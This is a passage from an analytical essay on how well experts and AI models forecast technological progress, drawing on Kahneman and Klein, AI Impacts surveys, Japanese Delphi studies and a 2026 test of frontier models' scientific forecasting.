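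Even an expert who has had good feedback can meet a situation that the feedback doesn't cover. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel frame has lost its heat shielding, where experience of ordinary fires is no guide. A capability that no AI system has is also new by definition. The researcher in the example has seen a hundred scaling predictions come true or fail, but she has never seen how low a model's error must be before it can plan a year of biology experiments. Cotra faced the same gap when she had to choose the effective horizon.

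The 25 experts who guessed which of two research ideas had worked better are a harder case for the theory, because they had years of experience with similar ideas and still did no better than chance. The short summaries they read probably contained useful clues, since a trained AI system did better than chance from the same kind of summary. Kahneman and Klein think people usually find clues that are simple and reliable, and that formulas do better when the clues are weak. The experts may have faced weak clues, in which case years of reading papers don't teach researchers to spot good ideas as well as experience teaches nurses to spot infections.

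Kahneman and Klein's theory is also about intuition, meaning judgments that come to mind without deliberate calculation. It doesn't cover a researcher fitting a curve and testing it, or a forecaster multiplying spending by the amount of compute a dollar buys. It applies to whatever they still have to judge by feel. In a feasibility judgment, that is mostly the link between error and ability. In a timing judgment, it also includes how other people will behave.

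### Do researchers know too little about money and chips?

Another possible explanation is that researchers don't know enough about budgets, factories and corporate strategy. Researchers who had never thought about these would presumably underrate them. AI Impacts' question about halving five inputs to AI progress provides a rough test.

The respondents ranked the falling cost of computing above better algorithms and researchers' effort, the two inputs they supply themselves, so they hadn't overlooked hardware.

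But a researcher can know that an input such as compute drives progress without knowing how fast it will grow, or whether chip factories will double their output by 2030. AI Impacts didn't ask respondents to forecast any of the five inputs, so their answers don't rule out this version of the explanation.

The wide scatter in the answers is a bigger problem for this explanation. Suppose two researchers both know that funding will be half of what everyone expects for years. One thinks this would leave progress unchanged, and the other thinks it would cut progress in half. If both had expected a capability in ten years, the first still says ten and the second now says twenty. They differ by a decade, despite knowing the same facts about funding, because they disagree about how funding affects progress.

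Real respondents disagreed more than this, since many answered "no difference" and many others "all progress lost", though some may have misread the question. They couldn't have learned the right answer from experience, because nobody can rerun the decade with half the money. Someone with five years in the field had also seen only half of that decade.

If missing economic facts were the main problem, forecasters should make their worst mistakes on spending and chips, and researchers should make more of these mistakes than other people. But Cotra came close on both and badly underestimated algorithmic progress, while superforecasters greatly underestimated the cost of training runs.

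The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 fits the explanation better. Its respondents, most of whom had some experience in AI, judged their own uncertainty well on benchmarks but badly on revenue. Someone who followed the companies' finances might well have noticed that the survey's starting revenue figure was outdated.

### Specialists in other technologies

Researchers have studied this problem for longer in other fields, mostly through Delphi surveys, which put the same questions to a group of experts in two or more rounds. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, analysed a German and an Austrian survey from the 1990s and found that the higher respondents rated their own knowledge, the more optimistic they were. Tichy attributes this to their involvement in the field and to underestimating how hard it is to realise an innovation and get people to use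 it.

The optimism was strongest for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones, which supports the idea that specialists overlook human obstacles more than scientific ones. A modest product improvement poses few scientific problems and a new way of organising work poses hardly any, so most of the remaining obstacles are costs, habits and customers.

However, optimism is a bias only if events turn out worse than the optimists predicted, and a comparison with less specialised respondents can't show that. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' greater optimism made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI benchmarks but less accurate on climate technology.

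Tichy also found that top experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. This makes it harder to fix the surveys of AI researchers by recruiting more people from leading companies. Those people know much more about unreleased systems and planned spending, but if Tichy's pattern holds for AI, they will also give the most optimistic dates.

*A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) starts from reviews of past forecasts. These find that experts are often badly overconfident, with the real cost or performance of a technology too often falling outside the range they gave. In a pilot study, Savage and colleagues tried to supply the missing knowledge by briefing some forecasters on the policy, economic and social factors that might affect a technology. Those forecasters gave wider ranges than the ones who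 got no briefing.

The reported effect is on the width of the ranges, not on their accuracy. Wider ranges are an improvement if the original ones were too narrow, as they often are, but widening any range makes it more likely to contain the answer. A forecast that a capability will arrive between 2027 and 2100 will probably be right, but it isn't very informative. It's also unclear whether the content of the briefing mattered. Hearing a list of things that might go wrong could make anybody more cautious, even if the list were entirely technical, so a fair test would give a third group a technical briefing of the same length.

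Japan has for years asked separately when a technology will be technically realised and when society will use it. NISTEP, its National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, describes a survey that collected both dates for each technology from 2,300 researchers, engineers and other experts. This may work better than AI Impacts' instruction to ignore adoption, because people who can give adoption its own date have less reason to let it affect the other one. The date of technical realisation is still a timing judgment, however, because it depends partly on funding.

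The Japanese surveys also provide a full list of old topics, including the failures, which the field of AI lacks. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys, from 1970 to 1991, had been at least partly realised when NISTEP's ninth survey reassessed them. About twenty years after each survey, 28% of the topics from 1970 had been fully realised, compared with 10% of those from 1991. Part of the decline may be due to the surveys' growing focus on fundamental science, which takes longer to produce results.

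These figures don't show whether the topics came true on the predicted dates, so they are better evidence about feasibility than about timing. Even for feasibility they are hard to interpret, because the remaining 30% might include some technologies that nobody can build, some that nobody wanted to pay for, and some that are merely late.

Another Japanese study, by NISTEP, compared answers from successive rounds of a Delphi survey. Repeating the questionnaire brought the predicted dates closer together, particularly dates for use in society and dates far in the future. In about a fifth of the topics, the date moved two or three years later. Between rounds, respondents learn what their colleagues think but usually learn nothing new about the technology. The convergence therefore doesn't show that the later dates were more accurate, but it does suggest that respondents weren't firmly committed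 to their original dates, especially for the kinds of predictions on which they get the least feedback.

The pandemic then led Japanese experts to reconsider their forecasts for reasons that had little to do with technology. In a follow-up survey described in NISTEP's *Perspectives of Science and Technology in the post COVID-19 era*, they moved the topics they had expected early even earlier and those they had expected late even later. They also brought forward topics related to health crises, automation and online communication. So experts do take social and economic events into account when those events are impossible to miss. They had made no allowance for such events in their original forecasts, and it's hard to see how they could have.

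### Is timing hard for everyone?

Research expertise may seem not to help predict dates, because nothing helps much. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of long-term political and economic forecasts, in which highly educated, experienced specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that the specialists failed because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. They illustrate this by asking what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

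The results of the 2022 tournament roughly fit this explanation. Experts did no better overall than superforecasters, and typical members of both groups failed to beat a simple trend rule. If the trouble were missing facts, people who have those facts should do better, but the tournament can't show whether they would because its experts specialised in threats to humanity, not in chip manufacturing or finance.

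AI is more regular than politics, though. Compute, algorithms and benchmark scores have followed fairly steady trends for years, and forecasters who extended those trends have sometimes done well. Where regularities exist but are weak, Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to beat human judgment, mostly because formulas are consistent. They cite a review of 136 studies that compared the two, mainly in psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, people did better in 8, and the other 65 found no difference.

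A 1970 experiment shows that consistency alone can improve judgment. Twenty-nine clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from the results of a personality test. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments and used it on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It used the same scores but weighed them the same way every time.

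The researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey gave dates for HLMI that depended heavily on whether they were asked for years or for probabilities. A researcher who always calculated the date from a compute requirement and a growth rate would give the same answer either way, but that answer could still be wrong if the growth rate were wrong, as Cotra's was.

Whether expertise helps may depend more on how soon the question is answered than on whether it concerns feasibility or timing. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks, while feedback on their long-term judgments is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Predicting next year's best score on a benchmark is a timing question, but the result is known in a year, and companies have already ordered most of the chips. Whether known methods are enough to build a robot surgeon is a feasibility question,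 and nobody may find out for decades. Steinhardt's good forecasts for 2023 fit this pattern, as does the mistaken belief of many language researchers that AI would need built-in grammar. The expert panel's LiveCodeBench Pro forecast doesn't, since a new model overtook the median prediction for 2026 almost at once.

### A test that asks "whether", "how" and "when"

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested these judgments separately in six AI models. They collected 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 in eight disciplines and turned them into several kinds of question, including whether an advance would happen, which of four approaches would achieve it, and in which month it would become public. All six models are older than the strongest systems of late 2026.

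For advances published after their training data ended, the models did best at choosing the right approach. GPT-5.4 did so 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When predicting whether an advance would happen, no model scored above 52.6%, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. The models also tended to predict dates that were too late, by an average of 5 to 36 months depending on the model.

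A model trained on much of the internet has presumably read plenty about budgets and markets as well as science, so it's hard to blame these results on the ignorance people suspect in researchers. Wu and colleagues also gave the models access to more of the earlier scientific literature, which improved their answers but left many of the errors in place. Human experts may fail for different reasons, though, and a model that forecasts badly may have had no practice.

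The "whether" questions don't measure feasibility alone either. One asked whether, by December 2025, a method would show that a type of compound strengthens the pain relief of opioids in mice without worsening their side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered "no", partly on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by that date, which is a sensible reason but concerns timing. The finding had appeared by then, and when the model was asked for a date, its answer was November 2029.

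The lateness results partly from how Wu and colleagues chose the questions. Suppose forty advances are due over the next four years, ten in each year, and a forecaster who can't tell them apart sensibly predicts two years for each. If the test closes after one year, it contains only the first ten, which took about six months on average. Her forecasts for those ten will seem about a year and a half too late, although her average for all forty was right. Wu and colleagues stopped collecting in March 2026, so their test leaves out every advance that hadn't happened by then, including many for which a model's date was too early.
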